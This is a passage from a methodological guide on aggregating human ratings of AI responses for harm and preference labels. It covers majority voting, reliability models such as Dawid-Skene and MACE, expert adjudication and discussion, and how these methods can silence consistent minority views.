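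3. **Have about 50 people rate every item, and record who gave each rating.** They should come from the same pool as the raters for the main project. At the 45 cents a rating that DIVE's researchers paid, 3,000 ratings would cost $1,350. If the purpose is to compare groups, the developer needs about this many people from each.
4. **Resample people at smaller sizes.** The developer draws 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 people, keeps all the ratings of each person drawn, and repeats this 1,000 times at each size. If raters in the main project will work in batches, the resampling should copy that arrangement. To allow for the choice of items, the developer also resamples the items each time.
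5. **Put each person back in the pool before drawing the next.** Otherwise, two draws of 40 people out of 50 share most of their members and look more alike than two new panels would. For the 40% item, the estimated share would appear to vary by 0.035 between panels of 40, when the true figure is 0.077. An agreement score is an exception, because a person drawn twice would agree with themselves. For that, the developer should draw without replacement and trust only sizes well below 50.
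6. **Compute the result at each size.** This may be the label, the share who object or the gap between two groups. To plan a comparison of models, the developer can do as Pandita and colleagues did, spoiling a known fraction of one model's responses and counting how often the test notices at each combination of items and raters.
7. **Choose the smallest size that meets the tolerance.** If none does, the developer can recruit more people for the pilot, accept a wider tolerance, or spend the extra ratings only on items where the first few raters disagree.

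## Combining ratings by majority vote or by estimated rater reliability

When several people rate the same preference comparison, developers usually combine their ratings by majority vote, according to *Diverging Preferences*. The main alternative is a reliability model, which estimates how often each rater makes mistakes and weights their ratings accordingly. Reliability models can beat a majority vote when raters are looking for a right answer and some are better at finding it. They can also wrongly count a consistent minority opinion as a series of errors.

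### When a majority finds the right answer

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that majority votes between two options become more reliable as a group grows, provided that one option is correct, each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and voters' errors are independent. Independence means that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, examines all three conditions.

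Whether there is a correct harm label depends on the question. If raters apply a written policy, the correct label is the one the policy implies. If the developer wants a population's majority opinion, that opinion is the correct label, and a randomly chosen member is by definition more likely than not to hold it. But if the developer wants to know whether it is right to tell the wedding jokes, there may be no correct label, since philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers.

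The second condition has to hold for harmful and harmless items separately. If 5% of responses are harmful, raters who call everything safe are right 95% of the time, but their majority vote will label every harmful response safe.

Independence is the least realistic condition. Even when raters vote secretly, they share instructions, evidence and cultural assumptions, and anything misleading in these pushes them all in the same direction. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on nine items in ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth, perhaps because it contains dangerous medical advice that sounds sensible. Their average accuracy is 75%. The table compares them with raters who are right 75% of the time on every item.

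| Raters | Majority is right, no misleading items | Majority is right, one item in ten misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% |
| 11 | 97% | 90% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Adding raters can't raise the second group above 90%, because most people are wrong about the misleading items however many of them vote.

### Ties, unsure answers and other thresholds

An odd number of raters prevents ties only when there are two options and every rater chooses one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists manual tie-breaking, in which a person inspects each item without a majority, among the methods dataset creators use. Tossing a coin or dropping the item takes less work, but a coin toss adds noise and dropping items removes the most contentious material.

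Developers face a similar choice with "unsure" ratings. Suppose four of ten raters call a response unsafe, three call it safe and three are unsure. "Unsafe" is the most common answer, and it still wins by 4 to 3 if the developer ignores the unsure raters. If the developer requires more than half of all raters to agree, the response gets no label. If the developer counts unsure ratings as safe, the label is "safe" by 6 to 4.

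Majority vote's threshold of one half is a choice, and a poor one when raters miss harm more often than they wrongly flag safe responses. Suppose each rater independently notices half of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. With five raters per response, a majority vote catches 50 of the 100 and wrongly flags about one safe response. Requiring only two flags catches about 81 and wrongly flags about 20, so total mistakes fall from 51 to 39.

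The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful response is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should label a response harmful whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. This chance can differ from the share of raters who flagged the response. In the example, two flags out of five mean a 62% chance of harm and one flag means only 8%, so even with a 20% threshold, the developer should require two flags. To calculate these chances, the developer has to know how often raters miss harmful responses and how often they flag harmless ones.

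### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Suppose three raters judge whether a response breaks a policy. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 79% of the time, so using the first rater's labels alone would be more accurate.

It can do this by weighting the votes. In 1982 Nitzan and Paroush showed which weights are best when the raters' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains. A rater with accuracy p gets the weight

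w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. "Best" means that no other rule gives a higher chance of a correct decision, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) puts it. This version of the formula assumes that both labels are equally likely before anyone votes.

The first rater's weight is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, and each of the others has a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The other two have a combined weight of 0.81, so the first rater outvotes them, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. When both disagree with the first rater, the odds are 4 to 1 that the first rater is right. Six raters with 60% accuracy would all have to vote against the first rater to win. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of 0, and a rater who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their votes count for the other side.

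But the developer doesn't know how accurate each rater is. It can measure this on items with gold labels, if it has any. Otherwise it could score each rater by how often they agree with the majority, but this may help very little. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested a rule of this kind with simulated raters who sorted products into categories. The rule barely improved on a majority vote, and with three votes per item the two methods gave identical results, plausibly because each rater supplied a third of the consensus used to judge them.

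### The Dawid-Skene model

The best-known way to estimate labels and accuracies together comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often doctors made errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. Their model assumes that each item has a hidden true label. It also gives each rater an error table, which for safety ratings contains two numbers: how often the rater marks harmful items as harmful, and how often they mark safe items as harmful. The estimation alternates between labels and errors:

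1. **Guess the labels.** The developer can start from the votes, so that an item with three "harmful" ratings out of ten has a 30% chance of being harmful.
2. **Estimate the error tables.** Treating these chances as correct, the algorithm calculates how often each rater marked harmful items and safe items as harmful. It also calculates what share of all items is harmful.
3. **Estimate the labels again.** For each item, the algorithm multiplies the share of harmful items by the probability that each rater would give the rating they gave if the item were harmful. It does the same for "safe", then divides the first product by the sum of the two to get a new chance that the item is harmful.
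4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** until the numbers stop changing.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of the third step in which the model overturns a majority. The paper's two categories are renamed "harmful" and "safe" here, and 20% of items are harmful.

| Rater | Marks harmful items harmful | Marks safe items harmful | Rating of this item |
|---|---|---|---|
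| First | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Safe |

The product for "harmful" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the product for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance that the item is harmful is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three raters rated it harmful. The chance is this low largely because only 20% of items are harmful. If half were, it would be 34%, and the item would still be labeled safe, against the majority vote.

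An error table for each rater contains more information than a single weight. A rater who labels 90% of harmful items and 90% of safe items as harmful has no effect on the result, because their rating is equally likely whether the item is harmful or safe. A very strict rater who is often wrong about safe items can still be useful, because their rare "safe" ratings are strong evidence that an item is safe.

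*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out two assumptions behind the model. The first is that a rater's chance of giving each label depends only on the item's true label, so the model can't represent someone who recognises racist abuse but not bad medical advice. The second is that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. Swapping "harmful" and "safe" throughout the model would fit the ratings equally well, so the algorithm has to start from labels that treat most raters as right, such as the majority's. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't tell true labels from deliberately false ones if too many raters are adversarial.

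### Ten raters and ten disputed items

The independence assumption matters most when a group of raters shares an opinion. Suppose ten raters judge 100 responses. They agree on 90, calling 60 safe and 30 harmful. On each of the remaining ten responses, the same three raters see harm and the other seven don't.

| | First estimate | After one round | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a disputed item is harmful | 30% | 0.002% | 0% |
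| Safe items that each of the three marks harmful | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful items that each of the seven misses | 9% | almost 0% | 0% |

The algorithm starts from the vote shares, so each disputed item has a 30% probability of being harmful. The two groups' estimated error rates are similar at this point, but a harmful label requires seven independent mistakes with a 9% chance each, which is far less likely than the three independent 10% mistakes required for a safe label. After one round, the odds against harm are about 45,000 to 1. The next estimate of the error tables therefore assigns the three raters ten false alarms among 70 safe items and the other seven no errors.

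A majority vote would also label the ten items safe, but the 7 to 3 split would show how many raters objected. The model replaces the 30% dissent with near certainty and gives the three raters less influence on other items. If one of the three calls a new response harmful and one of the seven calls it safe, the vote is tied, but the model labels the response safe with certainty.

The calculation can't distinguish three careless people from three people who recognise an insult that the others miss. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, notes that such models assume one hidden label per item, so they treat disagreement as unreliability rather than ambiguity. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) lists a "soft" version of Dawid-Skene, which keeps the estimated probabilities rather than choosing a label, among the methods that preserve a plurality of values. But those probabilities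 measure the model's confidence in a single answer, not the share of people who hold each view, so keeping them would still record the ten disputed items as unanimous.

The problem can be detected from the ratings, though. If each of the three raters independently marked one in seven safe items as harmful, all three would mark the same item about 0.2 times in 70 (70 × 1/7³). They did so ten times. This is extremely improbable under the model's assumptions, but its labels and error tables don't reveal the problem unless someone checks for it.

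### How reliability models perform in tests

Reliability models have done well where answers can be checked. In the simulation with product names, Dawid-Skene recovered the true category six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote, or 3.0 to 3.5 points more often without the adversarial raters. The advantage was 8.7 to 10.8 points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, a situation where a threshold of one half does badly.

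MACE, a simpler model, assumes that raters either give the correct answer or don't try. A rater who isn't trying picks from their own fixed mix of labels, whatever the item, for instance by always clicking the first option. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the model in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013), using crowdworkers' answers to three language tasks that also had expert labels. MACE was right 93% of the time on whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90% for majority vote. It was right 94% of the time on the order of events, compared with 93% for majority vote. Both scored 99% on the meanings of words, because nearly all the raters were right.

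Hovy and colleagues also dropped the 10% of items on which MACE was least confident, which raised accuracy on the first two tasks to 95% and 97%. This is reasonable for a grammar exercise, but on safety data it would remove borderline responses. It might also leave in the ten disputed items from the example, because a reliability model can be very confident about them.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied Dawid-Skene to a harder task, choosing the dictionary sense of 45 words in about 1,000 sentences each. They paid 228 crowdworkers for up to 25 ratings per sentence. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a label that usually came from one trained student. For 42 of the 45 words, at least 80% of the labels had an estimated probability above 0.99. However, these probabilities are only reliable if the categories are well defined. In 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", the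 students chose the sense of filling a want or need, while most crowdworkers chose satisfying a condition. The dictionary's next edition dropped the sense that the crowdworkers preferred. Much of that disagreement probably came from overlapping definitions, and estimating the raters' reliability can't fix that problem.

These methods remain common. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) uses majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and GLAD as standard comparisons. GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's formula for the chance that a rater is right as 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness)). When an item's easiness is near zero, all raters are effectively guessing, so a split can lower the item's estimated easiness instead of the minority's estimated ability. GLAD still assumes that each item has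 one correct answer.

Tests on harm and preference labels are scarcer, partly because there is often no true answer to score the methods against. *NUTMEG* avoids this problem by simulating 150 raters, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority, who try to report their own group's view but sometimes answer at random. As the groups differed on a larger share of items, majority vote, Dawid-Skene and MACE kept recovering the majority's view but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. The NUTMEG method, which resembles MACE but estimates a separate true label for each group, recovered most of both groups' views.

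The researchers also trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from the POPQUORN data. They compared majority vote, MACE, NUTMEG and no aggregation by how closely the resulting classifiers predicted the spread of ratings in each demographic group. On politeness, the classifier trained on NUTMEG's labels did best. On offensiveness, which is much closer to harm, no method was significantly better than another. The researchers attribute this to people disagreeing about offensiveness for individual reasons, such as how they felt about swearing in an encouraging comment, rather than along group lines. A reliability model helps little in that case, because the raters who disagree with the majority are neither careless nor a recognisable group.

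### Preference comparisons and Crowd-PrefRL

To estimate reliability, a developer needs several ratings per item and a record of who gave each one. Most comparisons in the early Anthropic and InstructGPT data had only one rater, whose choices can't be checked against anyone else's on the same item. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) reports that public preference datasets also often leave out rater IDs.

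Their own method combines preference comparisons with a technique called the spectral meta-learner. It measures how strongly each pair of raters agrees across all the comparisons, then gives more weight to raters who tend to agree with other highly weighted raters. The weights are the leading eigenvector of the matrix of covariances between raters. If errors are independent, raters agree beyond chance only because their ratings depend on the same correct answer, so the weights rank them by accuracy.

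Chhan and colleagues tested votes weighted by estimated rater reliability, using simulated raters who compared clips of simulated robots moving. Most of the raters were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. In crowds of 7, 11 and 15, the weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by less than four percentage points. Robots trained on the weighted labels also moved better, especially when some raters were much more accurate than others. The method requires every rater to judge every pair, which would be too expensive for most preference projects.

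It also assumes that most raters share one idea of good behaviour. Chhan and colleagues simulated 11 raters who wanted a robot to run forward and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in training, when the robot couldn't do both well, the majority's weights were above about zero and the minority's were below. The method's formula reverses a vote with a weight below zero, so when one of the four preferred the higher jump, the vote would count in favour of the other clip. Once the robot learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing and their weights were no longer separated.

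The weights are more useful for identifying a minority group of raters than for overriding its labels. With 110 raters in one group and 40 in the other, Chhan and colleagues used the weights to sort raters into groups, without knowing who belonged to which, and then estimated labels for each group separately. About 1% of the estimated labels were wrong for the minority, and none were wrong for the majority. Real raters are unlikely to divide so neatly, but a developer could run the same analysis before deciding whether one label per item is enough.

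### Majority labels in HateXplain

Majority voting can also hide a consistent difference of opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The study compares three versions of BERT, a small language model, trained on these ratings. The first learned from the majority labels, and the second from the share of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to make its prediction.

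| | Majority labels | Shares | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on divided posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence in wrong answers on hate/offensive splits | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that majority voting does damage that later training can't repair, so developers should change how they collect ratings. The accuracy figures only weakly support this. All three models were scored against the majority label, so a model that had learned the minority's view would have been marked wrong. Accuracy was also bound to fall on posts that divided the raters, because a single rater could have changed the label.

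The first model also did not match the majority label unusually often. On divided posts, it matched the majority label 58% of the time and a minority label 29% of the time, the same two-to-one ratio that copying one of the three raters at random would give.

The figures on confidence are better evidence. On posts that had split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", the first model's average confidence when it was wrong was 71%, and the third model's was 50%. A moderation system that sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore miss more of these posts if it were trained on majority labels. But some of the third model's lower confidence comes from averaging 106 outputs, and that model was also less accurate on posts that divided raters.

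Muhumuza and colleagues also report that raters chose only "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the 950 test-set posts that divided them. The significance test they cite for this figure instead compares how often raters disagreed about posts with each majority label, which was 67.9% for "offensive", 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal". "Offensive" lies between the other two labels, so it would attract the most disagreement even if raters were merely careless.

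The words raters highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence that they drew the line in different places. Among pairs of raters who gave such a post different labels, 58.2% shared at least half of their highlighted words. These raters seem to have noticed the same things and judged them differently, although a careless rater might also highlight an obvious slur. The researchers concede that with three raters per post, they can't rule out that one rater misread it.

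They recommend replacing the two harm labels with a graded scale. A developer who only needs to know whether a post is harmful can take the simpler step of merging "hate speech" and "offensive" into one category. This makes 405 of the 950 divided posts unanimous and reduces the share of divided posts in the test set from 49% to 28%.

### Matching the method to the item

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when a task doesn't require raters to draw on personal beliefs. For such tasks, like checking whether a response follows a formatting rule or names a banned chemical, a majority vote is enough if the raters are about equally good and rarely make the same mistake. A reliability model is worth using when some raters are much worse than others, or when raters miss violations more often than they flag ones that aren't there, as long as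 each person has rated many items that others also rated.

To learn what most people in a population would say, the developer should give each member of a representative sample one vote. Weighting people by their agreement with the others would distort the result by discounting unusual opinions. It is still fair to remove people who fail attention checks.

Neither method is justified when two groups of raters hold lasting, conflicting views about what counts as harm and the developer wants to respect both. A majority vote would impose the larger group's view. A reliability model would also classify the smaller group as inaccurate, so in the wedding example, the two deaf raters would lose influence over every other item they rated. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting people by how consistently they answer repeated, reworded and reordered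 questions. Someone who consistently dissents would keep their full weight, but the developer would still have to choose between two consistent groups.

Before relying on a reliability model, a developer can make three checks on its own data:

1. **Compare estimated with measured accuracy.** The developer hides items with gold labels among the others and checks whether the raters with low estimated accuracy really do worse on them. With 100 such items, the measured accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about eight points, which is enough to identify the worst raters. The gold items must include borderline ones, since the three dissenters in the example would get every easy item right.
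2. **Count shared errors.** For each pair of raters, the developer multiplies their estimated error rates to predict how often both should be wrong about the same item, then compares this with how often the model says they were. Large excesses mean that the errors aren't independent. The items involved will often show whether the cause is a misleading question or a shared opinion.
3. **Read the items where the methods disagree.** The developer looks at the labels on which the model overturned the majority, and at those where it is nearly certain despite a split of 7 to 3 or closer. If most of them concern one subject, such as religion or disability, the developer should ask the outvoted raters for their reasons before using the labels.

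## Settling disputed labels by expert review or discussion

Majority votes and reliability models use only the existing ratings. In adjudication, an expert or the original raters review a disputed item and decide its label. They may notice something that most raters missed, but they may also replace a real difference of opinion with a single view.

### Four procedures

| Procedure | What the dataset usually records | What disappears unless the developer saves it |
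|---|---|---|
| A third rater breaks the tie | The answer that two of the three gave | The dissenting answer and the reason for it |
| An expert decides | The expert's answer | How many raters disagreed with the expert |
| Raters discuss the item and vote again | The answer they settled on | Their first answers, and who gave way |
| The developer rewrites the guideline and collects new ratings | The new ratings | The old ratings, and the objections that the new wording overruled |

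A third rater is the cheapest option, but the label then depends on one person, as it does with a single rater. If there are more than two possible answers, the third rater may choose one that neither of the others chose. This happened on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) in one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, and a senior researcher settled those items. In *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a collection of grammatically analysed sentences, the third person could reject both earlier answers and correct mistakes that both people had missed.

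An expert who settles a disputed label can also record whether the disagreement matters. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior blood specialist settled disputes over questions about patients' records and noted whether each difference would have changed a clinical decision. Settling disputes can take a lot of work when each item involves many judgements. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two people checked AI models' reasoning and agreed at least 95% of the time on each yes-or-no question. But a dispute over any one step sent the whole response to the adjudicator, who had to review 823 of 2,598 responses (31.7%).

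Discussion raises agreement almost by definition, so agreement is more useful when measured beforehand. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), three people labelled 766 Reddit posts and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their kappa for toxicity before discussion was 0.69. In *DeliChess* (2026), trainees' agreement with a set of reference labels rose from 65% to 92% after they had seen those labels, and the researchers warn that the 92% doesn't measure independent agreement.

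Discussion can also produce a better guideline. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), raters who disagree have to discuss the case and propose a rule for similar ones. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that raters often put a harmful conversation in only one category when several applied, a problem that rewriting the guideline could fix. After a rewrite, the developer should also recheck some items on which raters had agreed, because the new wording may change those labels too.

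Some projects drop the items they can't settle, which makes their datasets look more clear-cut than the source material. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) excluded items with "irreconcilable ambiguity", partly to keep them from lowering the agreement figure. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) picked the two of three raters who agreed best after a first round and kept only the 313 of 350 sentences on which raters agreed.

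### How often discussion ends in agreement

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), had 36 sleep technologists work in panels of three. Each panel sorted 30-second stretches of a patient's sleep recording into five sleep stages, first separately and then in three rounds of written discussion. In each round, one expert reviewed every disputed stretch, saw the others' answers and reasons, and had to cite a rule from the official guidelines. The panels initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches (44%). Discussion resolved 2,876 of these disputes and left 1,667 (37%) unresolved.

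Disputes were more likely to persist when panel members differed in experience or had used different display filters and so saw slightly different images. The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement over whether a particular feature, such as slow brain waves, was present. This finding is partly circular, because experts who ended with different answers had to cite rules supporting those answers, and different rules mention different features.

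An earlier experiment let raters conclude that a dispute had no answer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks: deciding whether a product review was sarcastic, and whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. They put workers into groups of three with one dissenter. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label.

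Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. In groups of three, each additional member who called the case subjective roughly halved the odds of agreement. But members gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Groups also agreed less often when members contributed equally to the discussion, and when the split was two against one rather than one against one.

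### Reasons or pressure

A dissenter may change sides because of a good argument, because the others outnumber them, or because a second look reveals a mistake. To distinguish these causes, an experiment needs one group that sees the others' votes without their reasons, and another that simply answers again. The 2018 experiment had both groups, with 26 and 24 people. On sentences with known answers, workers' accuracy improved only when they could discuss the case. This is good evidence that reasons helped, at least on a factual task with written definitions. *Cicero* (2018) also found that workers on difficult language tasks became more accurate when they could argue back and forth than when they exchanged arguments only once.

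Schaekermann and colleagues also tested for pressure from the majority. In groups that began two against one, the original majority prevailed about half the time, which they take as evidence against groupthink. But the other half includes both groups in which the dissenter won and groups that never agreed. If most never agreed, dissenters rarely won, and the result would be compatible with considerable pressure. The workers also had a financial reason to agree, because they could earn a $0.50 bonus if the whole group chose the expert's answer.

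There is more direct evidence of conformity on moral questions. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) showed some participants a group's judgements and asked why they had changed their own. Among people whose views had become stronger, 46% to 64% of those who saw the group's judgements gave conformity as a reason, compared with 4% in the control group.

Panels of AI judges can also reach agreement without persuasion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), giving judges a second look with no information about the others raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 43% to 84%. Showing them the others' verdicts raised it to about 90%, and adding the others' reasoning raised it to about 94%. Most of the rise therefore did not depend on debate.

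Another test is to give the same disputes to two separate panels. If discussion leads people to the right answer, the panels should agree with each other as well as among themselves. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,100 chest X-rays and two panels of three radiologists, who didn't know who else was on their panel. Within two rounds of written discussion, the panels settled 88% of their internal disputes. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the two panels under three ways of combining their readings.

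| Finding | Majority vote, no discussion | Present if any reader saw it, no discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Discussion clearly brought the panels closer together on fractures and fluid, but for the other four findings it made little difference or slightly widened the gap. On one image, the panels reached opposite unanimous answers about whether a lung had collapsed. An observer who saw only one panel would have taken its answer as reliable.

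Discussion suits fractures best because a reader who has missed one can usually see it once a colleague points it out. A dangerous dose buried in a long chatbot answer is a similar problem. The table also suggests an easier method, since counting a fracture as present whenever any reader saw one worked as well as discussion. Judging whether affectionate jokes about deafness are harmful is more like judging how much fluid is too much, where people can see the same thing and set different thresholds.

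### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts agree when they rate AI responses on mental health. The team wrote prompts covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session, then independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist about their approach.

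The intraclass correlation for a single expert ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, well below the 0.40 that the researchers treat as the minimum for fair reliability. Averaging all three experts' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The table shows each expert's average score on four of the factors.

| Factor | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
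| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The experts also disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their scores were an average of 0.60 points from the mean for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD.

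In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical frameworks. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided harm. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and so counted a safe but cold response as a failure. Expert C emphasised cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about its user.

The experts disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 responses at 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A scored at 4, C scored 163 at 2.

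Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not resolve this disagreement, but the scoring guide probably caused some of it. Under the guide, a response scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. A response that has no disclaimer but recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep fits half of each description. A clearer guide would have helped, but whoever wrote it would have had to decide whether a disclaimer is essential, which A and C disagree about.

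Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as experts scoring in opposite directions. But a constant gap between experts can also make alpha negative, and expert C gave low scores almost throughout. Reviewing these disputes one at a time would mean making the same decision hundreds of times, so it would be better to decide once whether a disclaimer is essential.

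The researchers doubt that adjudication would help. The experts had already trained together, and longer discussion might produce conformity. Settling the disputes would also require someone to abandon a defensible clinical approach, and there may be no correct answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." These arguments are plausible, but the study didn't test them, because the experts never discussed their scores after rating. Because only one expert represented each framework and no items were repeated, the study also can't distinguish the effect of a framework from that expert's own habits.

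Physicians in general may differ less consistently in how strict they are. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences in their overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. This does not rule out that some physicians are strict only about certain kinds of answer. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and on about 13% otherwise, even when the medicine itself was uncertain. When a question is ambiguous or incomplete, adding the missing details may help more than asking another expert.

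### When one expert's label can be gold

If the developer had hired only Expert A, most of the responses would have been labeled as having acceptable boundaries, but almost none would have been if it had hired only Expert C. Averaging their scores doesn't avoid the choice. A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3, which the scoring guide defines as a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice, a description neither expert had chosen.

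One expert's label can reasonably serve as the gold label when the expert is checking a fact or applying a policy they have the authority to interpret. Otherwise it is one qualified opinion. The 34% gap between the experts and the crowd in DICES, for example, doesn't by itself show which group was wrong. The developer should say whose opinion the label is and what approach the expert takes. Having a second expert label a sample independently shows how much the labels depend on the choice of expert.

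### Which items to review, and what to keep

Review is worth paying for when the reviewer has something the raters lacked, such as a missed detail, specialist knowledge or authority over the policy. A developer can apply this as follows:

1. **Select disputes by size.** In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a gap of two or more points between two raters' scores leads to a discussion, and the raters record the final score with a written reason. The researchers only track smaller gaps, to look for consistent bias. For safety labels, the developer should also review any item that even one rater marks as severely harmful.
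2. **Ask the raters for their reasons before showing them anyone else's answer.** If they lacked information, the developer completes the item and collects new ratings. Factual disputes go to an expert, and disputes over the wording of a rule go to whoever owns the policy.
3. **Leave the remaining disputes unresolved.** When raters differ in their values, another opinion only adds one more vote.
4. **Check a random sample of unanimous items**, perhaps 5%, because raters can all make the same mistake.

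Whatever the outcome, the developer should add the decision to the original ratings instead of overwriting them. If one of the four raters who preferred B had misread the wedding request, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original ratings | 6 for A, 4 for B, each with a rater code |
| Ratings after discussion | 7 for A, 3 for B |
| Reason for the change | One rater had thought the user wanted to humiliate the friend |
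| Final label | A |
| Decided by | The policy's owner, under a rule that permits affectionate teasing |
| Remaining objection | Both deaf raters find jokes about deafness tiresome, whoever tells them |

Anyone using the dataset can then check whether the same raters are repeatedly overruled. The discussion is also worth saving. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye care workers learned which of their labels were wrong. They understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better when they also saw the experts' discussions.

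## Giving more weight to groups targeted by the content

In the record for the wedding jokes, the final label is A, and the deaf raters' objection appears only as a note. Some researchers argue that when content attacks, stereotypes or describes a group, ratings from members of that group should count for more than other people's, or even determine the label.

### Knowledge and fairness

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, offer two arguments for giving more weight to annotators from the targeted group. Members probably know most about the harms their group faces. Giving them more weight is also fairer, because a harmful statement affects them most.

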